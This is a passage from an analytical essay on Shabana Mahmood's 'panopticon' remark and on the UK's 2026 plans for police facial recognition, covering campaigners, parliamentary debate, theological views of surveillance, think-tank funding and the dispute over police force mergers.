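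The next day, Irish Legal News' *UK home secretary dreams of AI-powered 'panopticon'* reported that Katz had said there was no plan to introduce "mass surveillance of the population". The quoted words are his, but the article left out that he was talking about digital ID. A reader would have thought he had ruled out the panopticon, as Chakrabarti had asked him to do.

Katz's silence should not be treated as an admission, because ministers at this stage of a bill speak from notes about the amendment in front of them, as he said himself. The data protection rules he cited also apply to all police work, including facial recognition. But "necessary and proportionate" is a test that someone applies afterwards, case by case, so the public cannot learn from it which systems the government intends to build.

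### Campaigners and the plans of 26 January

Big Brother Watch and Liberty attacked the government's surveillance plans in the same fortnight that Mahmood's panopticon remark was reported, but their statements were about facial recognition and did not mention the panopticon. On 16 January, two days before The Telegraph printed Mahmood's words, Big Brother Watch posted a clip titled *Government RAMPING up facial recognition* (2026), in which its director, Silkie Carlo, spoke of "a massive expansion of the surveillance state".

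When the white paper came out on 26 January, Big Brother Watch (2026) said that few things British police had ever done threatened civil liberties as much as this expansion of facial recognition. Matthew Feeney, its advocacy manager, said that no liberal democracy had done anything on this scale, though he gave no comparison with other countries. He also said that police watchlists had included victims of crime and witnesses. The police might have a good reason to look for a frightened witness, but the government source had promised that the state would watch only offenders. Feeney wanted the police to stop using live facial recognition until a public consultation and a court case had finished.

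Ruth Ehrlich, Liberty's director of external relations, said the government was undermining its own consultation by announcing a major expansion before the public had finished replying (Liberty, 2026). She also objected to giving complex technology to police forces that "lack the expertise to govern it safely". Nation.Cymru's *Home Secretary defends rollout of live facial recognition to all police forces* (2026) reported that the consultation had opened in December and was due to close on 12 February, and that the new vans would follow the standards the Metropolitan Police already used.

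That gave forces some rules to work with in the meantime, but Ehrlich's complaint about timing is hard to answer. The Home Office had already decided that the police should use more facial recognition when it asked people how they should use it. It had said at the start that the consultation would lead to laws letting forces use the technology "with greater confidence and more often".

Campaigners and ministers also disagreed about what counts as watching someone. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues that the cumulative effect of live facial recognition amounts to mass surveillance, because people fall under suspicion automatically and often without knowing it. Ministers could reply that the police learn nothing about a passer-by whose face produces no match, and that the software deletes the data at once. Both descriptions are accurate, but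 campaigners consider the check itself an intrusion, while the government sees one only when an officer has a name.

In the South Wales case in 2019, the High Court agreed with the campaigners on this narrow point. It held that scanning a face interferes with a person's right to private life even if the police delete the result almost immediately. The scan can still be lawful, but the police need a justification for scanning people who have done nothing, as well as for stopping people who match.

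### Mahmood's own defence

Mahmood told the House of Commons on 26 January, when she presented the white paper, that a hundred years ago people had condemned fingerprinting as a threat to civil liberties, but nobody could now imagine policing without it. She said the same would prove true of facial recognition (Hansard, *Police Reform White Paper*, 2026).

The comparison fits searches of stored photographs better than live cameras. The police take fingerprints mainly from people they have arrested, whereas a camera van checks everyone on the pavement. Detailed legislation also governs when the police may take fingerprints and how long they may keep them. Facial recognition had no similar legislation in January 2026, when Nation.Cymru described its legal basis as "piecemeal".

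David Davis, a former Conservative minister, pressed Mahmood on mistakes, citing the Post Office scandal, in which courts relied on faulty accounting software to convict branch managers. He asked what error rate she would accept, whether people the technology misidentified should get compensation, and whether she would put the rules into an Act of Parliament. The deputy speaker was short of time and told Mahmood to answer one of the three questions. She did not directly answer any of them, saying that the government was consulting on safeguards and that she would make sure they were robust.

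Some victims of mistakes already get compensation. Wilding reports that in November 2025 South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man it had wrongly arrested over stalking offences, after facial recognition software placed him 32nd on its list of possible matches. But he had to bring a claim, and people can do that only if they find out that facial recognition led the police to them.

Other MPs asked about scope and bias. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, asked how the government would keep racial bias out of police AI. He also pointed out that the major AI companies are foreign-owned, and asked how ministers would stop foreign governments from taking the data and using it against the UK. Mahmood promised very high standards and "a high degree of transparency" from a planned National Police Service. Siân Berry, of the Greens, asked whether the new law would leave the Border Force, local councils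 and private companies free to use facial recognition without rules. Mahmood replied that "we are very much focused just on policing". By November the Home Office was planning to use the cameras for immigration enforcement, which is close to one of the uses Berry had raised.

*Mahmood defends rollout of facial recognition to all police forces*, by Wheeler, reports a BBC radio interview in which Mahmood said she made "no apology" for the policy. She said people had been talking about "Big Brother" societies for 20 years or more, and she rejected "that analysis". Law-abiding citizens would go about their business in security, she said, and "nothing about that will change". When the interviewer, Matt Chorley, pressed her on whether surveillance had any limits, she pointed out that many shops have CCTV but did not name a limit.

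She also told Chorley that the technology would help to "police protests more effectively". This is hard to reconcile with a promise to watch only criminals, because most people at a protest are acting lawfully, and a camera used to find one wanted man has to scan everyone there.

On LBC, another radio station, she argued that there is "no true liberty" for people who are too afraid of crime to leave home. The argument deserves a serious answer, because criminals do restrict other people's freedom. In the Lords on 20 January, a Conservative peer who sat on the British Transport Police Authority said that too many repeat offenders on bail were travelling by rail, and that live facial recognition could help stop them assaulting women and girls. A woman who stops taking the late train because she fears such men has lost some of her liberty, even though the state has not restricted it.

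Mahmood's argument that people cannot enjoy any liberty without safety supports cameras only to the extent that they make people safer, and the evidence for that is still weak. The rail trial in London scanned more than half a million faces without an arrest. Her argument would also justify almost any surveillance that reduced crime, including the kind she told the BBC she did not want.

She conceded to LBC that the technology was not "100% bang-on perfect", but said that courts would test it as they test fingerprints and DNA, and that the defence could challenge it. Court scrutiny helps people who stand trial, but it would not have helped Shaun Thompson, whom officers questioned in the street, or Alvi Choudhury, who spent ten hours in a cell, because neither case reached court.

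None of the 63 speakers in the Commons on 26 January mentioned the panopticon, and neither Wheeler nor Nation.Cymru reports Mahmood discussing it on the radio. She rejected the "Big Brother" label for the facial recognition plans but did not explain whom she had wanted the state to watch when she was justice secretary. The government source in The Telegraph came closer to explaining this, but MPs cannot question an anonymous source about who counts as a criminal.

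## Commentators and religious writers on being watched

Mahmood never explained whom she wanted to watch. Cook wrote that the inmates of her panopticon would be the public. Most other essayists also assumed that she meant everybody, and argued about whether the government could watch everyone and what the ambition revealed about Labour. Religious publications largely ignored the remark, although Christian scholars had been writing for years about how God's watching differs from a state's.

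### Could the government use a panopticon?

Chris Bayliss, a consultant on energy infrastructure in the Middle East, doubted that ministers would know what to do with a panopticon if they had one. Writing in UnHerd on 21 January, he said that fewer crimes were leading to a charge and the courts were already so busy that the government wanted to scrap jury trials. He asked what ministers would do with the people the new technology caught.

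Bayliss gave no crime figures, but his question is fair for tools that find suspects. If cameras help find more suspects than the courts can try, the backlog just grows. The problem is smaller for tags, which monitor people the courts have already sentenced or put on bail. If curfew tags reduce reoffending, the courts will have fewer cases to hear. The probation service would have been a better example for Bayliss, because it has too few staff to deal with the alerts it already gets.

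He also thought that ministers mention AI mainly to sound up to date, and that few of them understand it. He expected police officers to treat it as an oracle and stop using their own judgment. He predicted that Britain would get "more police reports with em dashes", which many readers associate with chatbots, rather than a panopticon. The football match that an AI tool invented for West Midlands Police fits his prediction well. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, resigned over the affair.

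### What writers thought the remark gave away

In the same article, Bayliss made the darker argument that governments had used technology to solve political problems, and that this revealed the state's "impulse for control". His examples were care.data (a 2014 scheme to bring patients' GP records into one database), the Online Safety Act and the plan for national ID. The Critic quoted the passage with approval and added no cases of its own.

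The government abandoned two of his three examples. It scrapped care.data, and it dropped compulsory digital ID a few days before he wrote. The Critic dismissed the second decision as a bid for popularity. But if a government gives up a surveillance scheme because voters dislike it, voters can still restrain it. That counts against the magazine's claim that escaping constant surveillance is now "an almost impossible task".

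Common Weal was more careful than most, and conceded that Labour "does not yet have a Panopticon policy". It treated the remark as evidence of how ministers think. It argued that before a government can legislate for surveillance, people have to be able to imagine it and come to see it as sensible and modern. This would explain why a comment about a job Mahmood had left might still matter.

The history doesn't fit very well, though. Police forces started searching custody photographs by face in 2014 and were scanning crowds at the Notting Hill Carnival two years later, both without a minister praising Bentham. Common Weal made a stronger point when it complained that politicians present surveillance as inevitable, which makes objectors look old-fashioned. Mahmood did much the same in the Commons when she compared critics of facial recognition with people who once objected to fingerprinting.

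To show how surveillance trains people to control themselves, Common Weal gave the example of a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road. Most people would call that a good habit, and it is the kind a probation officer hopes an offender will pick up. The example shows that people can absorb a rule without anyone enforcing it, but whether this is oppressive depends on the rule and on who gets to challenge it.

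Other writers thought Mahmood had unintentionally revealed something, but disagreed about what. Liberal England, a blog by a Liberal, took her remarks as a statement of Labour's real beliefs. Europinion's *Efficiency Over Humanity* described a "rightward pivot" and a betrayal of the party. These can't both be right, and Mahmood's words do not support one over the other. The writers seem to have read into a single sentence what they already believed about Labour.

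The Libertarian Alliance's *Shabana Mahmood and the Last Argument of Power* argues more generally that a government that thinks itself legitimate rules by persuasion, and that only a ruling class that has lost its authority needs to monitor people. Blair does not fit this theory easily, since he won three general elections in a row and still tried to introduce identity cards. The essay also credits Bentham with Foucault's phrase about "conscious and permanent visibility", which makes Bentham sound more like his most famous critic than he was.

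### Does nobody care?

In *Britain is becoming a surveillance state, but no one seems to care* (The Spectator Australia, 1 February 2026), Alex Klaushofer examined the government's consultation on facial recognition. She complained that the government asked which technologies the law should permit but never whether the police should scan crowds at all. One question concerned software that would predict a crime from someone's body language, and another concerned picking out wanted people by their hats and coats. The Home Office also suggested that the public could approve future technologies in advance, so that Parliament would not have to consider each one.

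These details are more worrying than most of what other essayists found in the panopticon remark because they come from a document about future law. An officer who gets an alert about the way a man is standing has no photograph to compare him with.

But Klaushofer writes about what ministers asked, and she gives little evidence of whether the public cares. She cites no opinion polls, though she does mention Shaun Thompson, who clearly cared, since he was taking the police to court after a camera wrongly matched him.

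She also wrote that societies that imposed mass surveillance have generally ended in revolution or collapse, apart from surviving regimes such as China and North Korea. She had visited museums in Berlin, Lisbon and Tirana that display old surveillance equipment. The dictatorships that used it also locked up their opponents, so we cannot infer from their fall what surveillance does to a country with free elections. Her remark that Albania still suffers from the effects of surveillance, long after its dictatorship ended, is more relevant, because such harm would not depend on a government falling.

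### Did anyone defend Mahmood?

None of these writers defended the remark. The Spectator Australia came closest on 21 January, when it called using data about where crimes happen to direct the police "welcome and sensible". It still found the panopticon remark sinister, and joked that Labour had kept it out of its manifesto.

The author's main worry was that officials would not let the police follow the data if it pointed towards ethnic minorities. The article mentions a Metropolitan Police gang crime database that closed because too many of the suspects on it were black. This treats concern about bias as a political taboo, but laboratory tests had found bias in the police's software. Checking for it protects innocent people and saves detectives from chasing them.

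In Scoop, Binoy Kampmark, a lecturer at RMIT University in Australia, considered a generous reading, that Mahmood might have been thinking of Bentham as a reformer. Bentham faced a savage penal system and promised that his building would reform prisoners' morals and preserve their health. Kampmark rejected this reading largely because he believed she had applied the idea to "the population as a whole", but her sentence does not do that.

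Kampmark's own evidence fits the narrower reading better. He described a 2025 pilot in which people released from prison under supervision film short videos of themselves on their phones, and AI confirms their identity. Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, said this kept "the watchful eye of our probation officers" on offenders wherever they were. His phrase is very close to Mahmood's "eyes of the state", and it is plainly about offenders. It shows that her old department was talking about supervision in this way only a few months before the party, though it doesn't prove what she meant.

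### The religious press

Few religious writers responded directly to the remark. The British Christian publications Church Times, Premier Christianity and Seen & Unseen do not appear to have published a response.

Prophecy Update's *UK government is designing and installing a Digital Identity Panopticon* (2026), a post on an end-times blog, cited Mahmood. It claimed that she aimed, "by her own admission", to build a digital identity system to monitor citizens constantly, but she had not mentioned digital identity in the quoted passage. The post also said the government could build its panopticon without anyone adopting a new form of ID, so even the retreat on compulsory ID could not count against the claim.

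Four days later the traditionalist Christian site Nuntiatoria published *Watching the Watchers* (2026), a more measured essay on facial recognition that does not mention the panopticon remark. It accepts that Britain's political system is very different from China's, but warns that the two countries could end up with similar equipment. It points out that cameras may scan people on their way to religious services. If the police delete unmatched faces, as they say they do, it is harder to build a record of who goes to church or mosque, but worshippers cannot check whether the police have deleted them.

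The essay contains almost no theology, and a secular civil liberties group could have published most of it. The religious argument about surveillance comes from older work. In an article about Beijing that predates the remark, Seen & Unseen said that Christians may believe in God's kindly gaze but are "rightly wary of devolving that omniscience to fellow humans".

### God's watching and the state's

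Bentham seems to have noticed the likeness between his inspector and God. In *Contra Bentham*, Alistair Duff describes early sketches of the panopticon among Bentham's papers in London. One carries a line from Psalm 139, addressed to God, that includes the words "spiest out all my ways". Bentham later wrote, in a passage reproduced in *The Panopticon*, that hiding the inspectors would give prisoners "the sentiment of a sort of omnipresence". Duff calls the panoptic "a theological category" and suspects that most theologians would advise leaving it as one.

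The theological and sociological work on being watched predates Mahmood's conversation with Blair by about five to fifteen years, so none of it is a reply to her. In *Surveillance and the Eye of God* (2014), the Canada-based sociologist David Lyon treats the panopticon as a turning point. In his view, Enlightenment thinkers prized a detached, objective way of seeing, and Bentham's design turned this into a secular version of omniscience. Lyon wants to replace it with an ethic of care, drawing on the biblical story of Hagar, an enslaved woman who runs away from her mistress and calls God the one who sees her.

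In *Big Brother Is Listening to You* (2014), a Christianity Today review of two books about American spying, Lyon says that biblical writers who describe God as watching soon turn to God's concern for the weakest, such as orphans, widows and strangers. On this view, God watches people for their own good, while a state usually watches them for someone else's benefit.

The story of Hagar is less comforting than this suggests, since in Genesis the angel who finds her tells her to go back and submit to her mistress. Churches have not always described God's gaze as kind, either. In *to Christian people*, Eric Stoddart, a theologian who has written two books on surveillance, criticises the picture of God as a potentate looking down on his kingdom, whose subjects behave because they know he sees them. Bentham's prison was supposed to work the same way. Stoddart admits that churches have used this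 picture of God to control people, and that inquisitors went as far as hurting them for the good of their souls. Lyon likewise told Church for Vancouver that Christians had used teaching about the "eye of God" to justify repressive surveillance.

Stoddart therefore starts with the crucifixion. The authorities watched Jesus before they killed him, so Christians who believe that Jesus is God believe in a God who knows what it is like to be watched. Stoddart thinks such a God watches in solidarity with people harmed by surveillance. Psephizo's *What is a Christian response to surveillance capitalism?*, which introduces a booklet by Mark Ireland about technology companies, makes a similar contrast between watching to control people and watching to set them free. A priest commenting below the article gave an example from the pandemic, when his church's hierarchy sent him a great many instructions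 but no message asking how he was.

The Church of Scotland's *Surveillance and Social Justice*, a 2017 report to its General Assembly, applies Stoddart's idea to everyday cases. Jack has dementia, and a mat by his front door alerts his daughter if he goes out at night. David, who has chronic anxiety, loses three weeks of benefits for arriving late at the Job Centre. Both men are under surveillance, but Jack's daughter wants to know where he is because she is worried about him. The Job Centre's record of David's lateness omits the most important fact about it, his anxiety.

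The Church of Scotland also sees a difference in the kind of knowledge involved, drawing on the Quaker theologian Rachel Muers's idea that God knows people within a relationship and does not collect information about them. Secular experts had taken a similar view when they advised ministers to use technology to support an offender's relationship with a probation officer. An officer who knows a man is more likely to find out why he missed his curfew than one who has only read his file.

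The contrast between God and the police is sharper on mercy. The report quotes American Presbyterians who said in 1973 that God "in his mercy can decide to forget the past", and that people should therefore be slow to demand or expose one another's records. Police databases are much less likely to discard old records, which is how one mistaken arrest of Alvi Choudhury led to another.

But forgetting is riskier for a state than for God. Christians believe God knows whether someone has really changed, while a police force that deletes a violent man's record may leave his next partner without a warning. Deleting pictures of people who have done nothing wrong, such as Choudhury, doesn't carry that risk or require mercy.

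The Church of Scotland also objects to systems that label someone a wrongdoer because of what people like him have done. It contrasts them with a God who gives people a new name and a new future. The objection would apply to a police list of dangerous men if officers added a man because he resembled earlier offenders, but it would be much weaker if they added him because several women had separately accused him of violence.

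The comparison with God helps a government least on accountability. Believers do not generally expect God to answer to an inspector or a court. A minister could not reasonably claim the same exemption, because officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse their power. Lyon calls legal limits on surveillance important for democracy, and the American review he discusses warned citizens against "wholly trusting" public officials.

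None of these writers wants to abolish surveillance. In *to theologians*, Stoddart says that removing cameras from transport hubs would be politically disastrous. In *SRT at 50* (2020), he supports contact tracing during the Covid pandemic as a way of looking after other people, and asks whether it would help the poorest first. The publisher's summary of *The Common Gaze* says he interprets surveillance through God's particular concern for the poor. Lyon later took up the same idea and described a form of watching for the common good that puts the suffering of marginalised people first.

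The principle of solidarity with people under surveillance is easiest to apply when the person being watched is also the one most in need of help, as is often true of the patients, migrants and people on benefits whom much of the theology discusses. It is harder to apply to offenders. A man who leaves prison after attacking his partner may be poor, ill and lonely, while she may be living in a caravan because she is afraid of him. Both are vulnerable, and a tag that protects her also restricts him, so the principle doesn't settle which of them should come first.

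Lyon says that an ethic of care goes much deeper than appeals to privacy or human rights. That may be true, but it would be difficult to rely on in court, whereas offenders have won cases against the police by relying on their right to privacy. An official can also describe almost any monitoring as care. The Gospel Coalition's *Theological Perspectives on a Surveillance Society*, Brian Brock's review of Stoddart's earlier book, suggests a sensible way to use care and rights together. In Brock's summary, privacy can limit surveillance but cannot define its proper purpose, and Stoddart wants care to complement rights, not replace them.

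### Mahmood's faith and the attacks on it

Mahmood, the first Muslim woman to serve as home secretary, also spoke to Blair about her religion at the same event. The conversation touched on 2003, when Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications chief, cut off questions about religion by saying "We don't do God." According to Eastern Eye, Mahmood replied, "I can do God." She said her faith had called her to public service.

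She also told Blair that she believed life was a test and that people were "accountable to God" for how they used the privileges they were born with. She said her own privileges included the parents who raised her and the country that educated her. She was talking about what kept her going in politics despite online abuse, and the newspaper's account does not connect these remarks with prisons, policing or AI.

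A minister who expects God to judge her may well be more careful with power. But the public cannot see that judgment or appeal against it, so it cannot replace courts and inspectors. The Christian theology of surveillance is also a poor guide to what Mahmood believes. Stoddart says he does not claim to know how other religions frame the world.

At least one online writer blamed the panopticon remark on Islam. *From Bentham to Mahmood, The Islamic Imperative for the UK's Panopticon*, a newsletter essay by amuse, calls Mahmood Britain's "first female Islamic Home Secretary" and accuses her of working towards an Orwellian police state. Yet the essay never identifies an Islamic imperative. It does not quote a religious text, a Muslim thinker or anything Mahmood has said about her faith, and it traces the idea of the panopticon through Bentham, Foucault and George Orwell.

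The essay's actual argument is about immigration. The writer claims that migrants from North Africa and Islamic societies cannot integrate, that Britain has therefore lost its shared values, and that the government now needs surveillance to hold the country together. The essay gives no figures to support the claim about integration. The history of tagging also suggests a different cause, the shortage of prison places.

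The same essay credits a better argument to the commentator Sam Ashworth-Hayes. He observed that a system of constant visibility has to see everyone to identify anyone, so it can't be confined to criminals. This is true of live facial recognition cameras but not of ankle tags. The argument doesn't depend on the home secretary's religion.

Nothing in the passage The Telegraph printed supports the attack on Mahmood's faith. She did not mention Islam. She named Bentham as her source, and the scripture on his early sketch of the panopticon came from the Psalms. The belief that God sees everything is common to Muslims, Christians and Jews, so it could hardly explain why one minister wanted the state to see everything too. Muslims in Britain also have reason to be wary of surveillance, since they are among the groups that, according to the Church of Scotland, others treat as suspicious outsiders.

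## What the episode showed about the politics of police reform

Mahmood kept her job despite the panopticon remark and the attacks on her religion. When Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, became prime minister in July 2026, he left her at the Home Office. Of the six senior ministers listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), only Mahmood and Pat McFadden stayed in the same post. McFadden had been in the audience at Blair's party. Mahmood was still home secretary on 18 November, when she spoke to police leaders at their annual summit. She was in political trouble by then, but mostly over how many police forces the country should have.

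### The leadership question

Many of Blair's guests in December 2025 were wondering whether Mahmood would be the next prime minister. Rentoul, who wanted her to be, wrote that it felt like Blair "anointing a successor". Blair never said so, and Rentoul inferred it partly from how Blair began a question with "The Labour Party", paused for a long time, and then asked how she would bring a divided party together.

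There is reason for some caution about the panopticon remark, because Mahmood was speaking to people who admired bold reform, and at one point she told them to "go big or go home". A politician in that position is likely to describe her plans at their most ambitious. The phrase "ultimate vision" sounds much grander than what her old department was working on, which was roughly more ankle tags and quicker reports of missed curfews. But she could want to impress her audience and still be sincere, and she also told them that she really believed in what she was doing.

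The audience may also help explain why nobody objected. As prime minister, Blair had tried to introduce identity cards, and his institute campaigns for digital ID and for AI in government. Rentoul called the guests "ultra-Blairite", and few of them were probably shocked by the idea that the state should use technology to track people.

### Larry Ellison's money

The institute's funding is much better documented than its influence. In September 2025, three months before the party, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2025) published a joint investigation with the British outlet Democracy for Sale, based on the institute's accounts, American non-profit filings and interviews with 29 current and former staff. The main finding, reported in both the New Statesman and Democracy for Sale's *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, was that the personal foundation of Oracle's co-founder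 had given or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. The institute had grown to more than 900 staff in at least 45 countries.

More than 60 per cent of that money was only pledged when the reporters added it up, going by figures from Agência Pública, a Brazilian investigative outlet. It reports that Ellison's foundation provided $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged $218 million since. The two add up to $348 million, which matches the British figure at the exchange rate of the time. The foundation may have paid some of the pledges by now.

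Ellison also has a commercial interest in what governments do with their data. Oracle had earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, according to figures from the procurement analysts Tussell cited by Lighthouse Reports. Agência Pública reports that when Blair asked Ellison what governments should do about advanced AI, Ellison replied that a country should first "unify all of their data" so that an AI model could use it. Oracle is best known for database software, so governments that took this advice might well buy more of its products. Former employees of the institute told the investigators anonymously that they worried about Blair's influence on AI regulation and, through him, Ellison's.

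None of this shows that Ellison had anything to do with Mahmood's remark. Naked Capitalism reproduced a post that called big technology companies the "paymasters" of people like her, but the donations that Lighthouse Reports traced went to the institute and another Blair charity. Mahmood named Bentham as her inspiration. Serco and Allied Universal, not Oracle, run tagging.

An institute proposal that appeared in the Ministry of Justice's plans, or a record of meetings with officials shortly before a decision, would be better evidence of influence. Such influence would not be improper in itself, since think tanks exist to persuade governments. It would be a concern if the advice served a donor's business and the public could not tell.

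Ellison's money clearly helped to build an organisation whose Christmas party ministers want to attend. The home secretary spent 23 minutes on its stage in front of several of her colleagues. Critics are entitled to ask why a privately funded institute has so much access to ministers, but we can't tell from that access where her ideas came from.

### Critics who wanted different things

Mahmood had critics in almost every party, but they never formed a single opposition. Shami Chakrabarti, who had served in Jeremy Corbyn's shadow cabinet, feared total surveillance. The Liberal Democrat Baroness Brinton was mainly worried about databases, and the Greens objected to the principle. David Davis, a Conservative and longtime civil liberties campaigner, wanted an Act of Parliament, which ministers could give him while conceding little to the Greens.

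The Conservative leadership was in a weak position to criticise police cameras, because the party was in government when the police began using facial recognition to search custody photographs and as those searches increased. The Liberal Democrats were in coalition with the Conservatives when the searches began, though that coalition also passed the law that cut back the DNA database.

It made more sense for the Conservatives to attack digital ID than facial recognition, as their home affairs spokesman in the Lords, Lord Davies of Gower, did on 20 January. Everybody would have had to deal with a compulsory ID scheme, including people who never visit a city centre. Facial recognition cameras require no effort from the people they scan, many of whom never notice them, so it is much harder to anger voters about them.

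Shaw (2026) reports in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* that the Conservatives and Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, both oppose the police force mergers in Mahmood's white paper. Another common complaint on the right is "two-tier policing", the belief that officers treat some groups more leniently than others. Mahmood responded to it in November with a new impartiality standard, which the College of Policing will write. Some people who make this complaint may fear more cameras because they object to how the police choose their targets, while others may welcome a machine that they expect to treat everybody alike.

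Online writers made the boldest claims about the quotation. *Shabana Mahmood and the Last Argument of Power* introduced it as a plain statement of what the British state "now intends to do", and Liberal England called it a "dream of total state surveillance". These claims made the remark famous, but a minister could answer them by pointing out that Mahmood had been talking about a previous job.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch made arguments that were harder to answer and did not depend on Mahmood's reference to Bentham. Its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) says that facial recognition has spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation, and that the government's plans for more deployments make new rules especially urgent. It also discusses "inferential" technology, software that guesses such things as people's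 mood or intentions from how they look or move.

The group had also made its main demand before the remark. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the group's director, Silkie Carlo, responded to the launch of the consultation by saying that a government that took it seriously would stop police using facial recognition until it was over. The government did not do this, either then or after the row in January.

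### What the public thinks

The Home Office said in November 2026 that its consultation had found "strong support" for facial recognition, along with a need for stronger safeguards. A consultation is a poor way to measure support, because it only includes people who care enough to reply. They may be police suppliers, campaigners or people with a bad experience of being stopped, and may not resemble the rest of the population.

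The Home Office also drew on a nationally representative survey. Its formal response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), describes research with 3,920 adults in England and Wales, a sample large enough for the usual margin of error to be under two percentage points. The researchers asked how acceptable people found different uses of facial recognition and what worried them. They were right to separate the uses, because the wording of a question can easily decide the answer. Someone who is happy for the police to use a camera to find a rapist may be less happy for them to use the same camera to check her face every time she goes shopping.

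We can't tell from the consultation or the survey whether the panopticon remark changed anyone's mind. The consultation had been open for more than six weeks when the remark became news, and it closed less than four weeks later. The survey was about police use of facial recognition, whereas Mahmood's "ultimate vision" was for another part of the justice system. A fair test would have meant asking similar people the same questions before and after 18 January.

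### Did the backlash change the law?

Ministers were already planning a new law on facial recognition before Mahmood spoke to Blair. The Home Office (2025) opened its consultation on 4 December, six days before the party. Its launch statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), says the government had spent the past year listening to all sides of the debate. Mahmood was at the Ministry of Justice for most of that year.

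The plan for a single watchdog also came first. In December the Home Office proposed a body to take over the work of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. Existing oversight had been weak. According to Biometric Update, when William Webster became commissioner on 1 November 2025, the biometrics role had been vacant for nearly a year and the surveillance camera role for longer.

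Some of the details did change between January and November.

| | By late January 2026 | Mahmood's evidence, 7 July | Government decision, 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific law | Consultation under way | Rules to go into a police reform bill | New statutory framework and a code of practice |
| Oversight | One new body proposed | "A single expert body" | Watchdog that can seek a court injunction against a force |
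| Users besides the police | Mahmood "focused just on policing" | No decision on private companies | Other public bodies covered; separate legal code for businesses |
| When police may use live cameras | No specific statute | Details still undecided | Only where officers believe wanted people could be present |

The clearest shift was in who has to follow the rules. In January Mahmood was concentrating on the police. In July the crossbench peer Lord Anderson asked her whether shops would also be regulated, and she said she had not decided. By November the government had promised a legal code for businesses. Mahmood's critics can fairly count this as progress, but the panopticon row probably did not cause it, since the row was about state power and this change restricts shopkeepers. The consultation is a more likely cause, because it asked who the framework should cover.

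The new condition for using live cameras comes closest to answering the charge that the state wants to watch everyone. How much it restricts the police will depend on what counts as believing that wanted people "could be present". An officer could honestly believe that about Oxford Street on any afternoon. The condition would be much tighter if officers had to name the people they expected to find and explain why they expected them there, because they could then no longer set up a camera just because a street was busy.

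Even with its new power, the watchdog will not be able to switch off a camera itself. The Home Office expects it to go to court only in "extreme cases" where a force has failed to follow the rules, and a judge would then decide. But the biometrics commissioner had no such power in 2014, when the police made their custody photographs searchable by face.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but listed seven questions it leaves open. They include who would judge whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, whether the new body would have enough money, and which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code of practice. The last question matters because changing an Act normally takes another Act, while ministers can usually revise a code with much less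 scrutiny.

He had watched recent deployments of live facial recognition and found that forces used it differently. He expects it to spread into existing camera networks, officers' body-worn cameras and drones. If that happens, a law written mainly for vans and fixed cameras will soon be out of date, so he thinks Parliament must be able to add new technologies to it, though there is a risk that adding them becomes a formality.

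### Five months or twelve weeks

The government was slow to reach these decisions. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Work of the Home Office* (2026), a transcript of evidence Mahmood gave to peers on 7 July, records the committee's chair, Lord Foster of Bath, asking why she still could not say what the law would contain, five months after the consultation closed. Mahmood said she did not think five months was "bad going". But when her department opened the consultation, it had promised a response within 12 weeks, by early May. It published one on 4 November, about six months late.

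Foster also asked why she had allowed the police to move from mobile cameras to fixed ones before the new law was ready. She replied that the police already had a legal basis, because the courts had ruled that the way forces were using live facial recognition was lawful. About 18 forces had used it in some form by then. She wanted legislation because it would give all 43 forces the same clear rules and because the judgments covered only current uses of the technology.

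Those rulings weakened the campaigners' position. In the past, the authorities had retreated because they lost in court. Once judges accepted the current use of live cameras, the campaigners had to rely more on persuading ministers and Parliament, and ministers were in no hurry. Mahmood could let the cameras spread under the existing law while she worked on the new one.

Nobody in that exchange mentioned the panopticon, nor does it appear in the Home Office's November announcement or Webster's statement. Civil liberties groups were still calling live facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate" that month, TechRadar reported, but those objections concern what the cameras do and don't depend on Mahmood's remarks.

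### The row that did change her plans

Mahmood met much stronger resistance over the number of police forces. The white paper proposed a National Police Service above a smaller number of regional forces, with local policing areas below them. She asked Lord Hogan-Howe, a former Metropolitan Police commissioner, to recommend how many regional forces there should be. Shaw understands that Hogan-Howe's unpublished recommendation is fewer than twelve, down from 43. Swindon could then share a force with Land's End, 240 miles away.

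Twenty-nine police and crime commissioners (the elected officials who oversee police forces) and two deputy mayors wrote to Burnham asking him to stop the mergers. The 31 signatories, eleven of whom represent Labour, argued that forces already share a lot of work and that there is no evidence larger forces perform better. The commissioners also have a personal stake, because the white paper would abolish their jobs. Steve Rotheram, the Labour mayor of the Liverpool City Region and a friend of Burnham, called regional super-forces "a strange step backwards" for local democracy.

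There is a serious case for mergers. Bigger forces could share specialist detectives and back-office staff, and a few forces short of money see a merger as their best chance of survival. Sir Andy Cooke, who retired as chief inspector of constabulary in March, told MPs that it would be a "massive mistake" to abandon the reforms. But Sir Stephen Watson, the Greater Manchester chief constable, who supports mergers, thinks they would initially cost a couple of billion pounds.

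The opposition to mergers had an effect within weeks of Burnham's arrival. Mahmood told the Home Affairs Committee on 15 September that she had asked Hogan-Howe to retest his evidence in light of the new government's policy of devolving power to local areas (*The work of the Home Office*, 2026). Shaw says that people who know Burnham doubt he has much interest in police reform, and that he is thought to be lukewarm about mergers.

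By 18 November Mahmood was presenting the programme differently. The Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) puts about 200 local commands first and describes the reforms as "bottom-up". The white paper had already included local policing areas, so the change was largely one of emphasis. Still, the announcement quotes a supportive director of the Police Foundation, a think tank, who spoke of regional forces as something that might "eventually" exist.

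Unlike the critics of surveillance, the critics of mergers held elected office, many of them in the governing party, and they had a new prime minister who had been a mayor. They could also tell people exactly what they would lose, a police force named after the place where they lived, while it is much harder to show a shopper what she loses when a camera checks her face and deletes the result.

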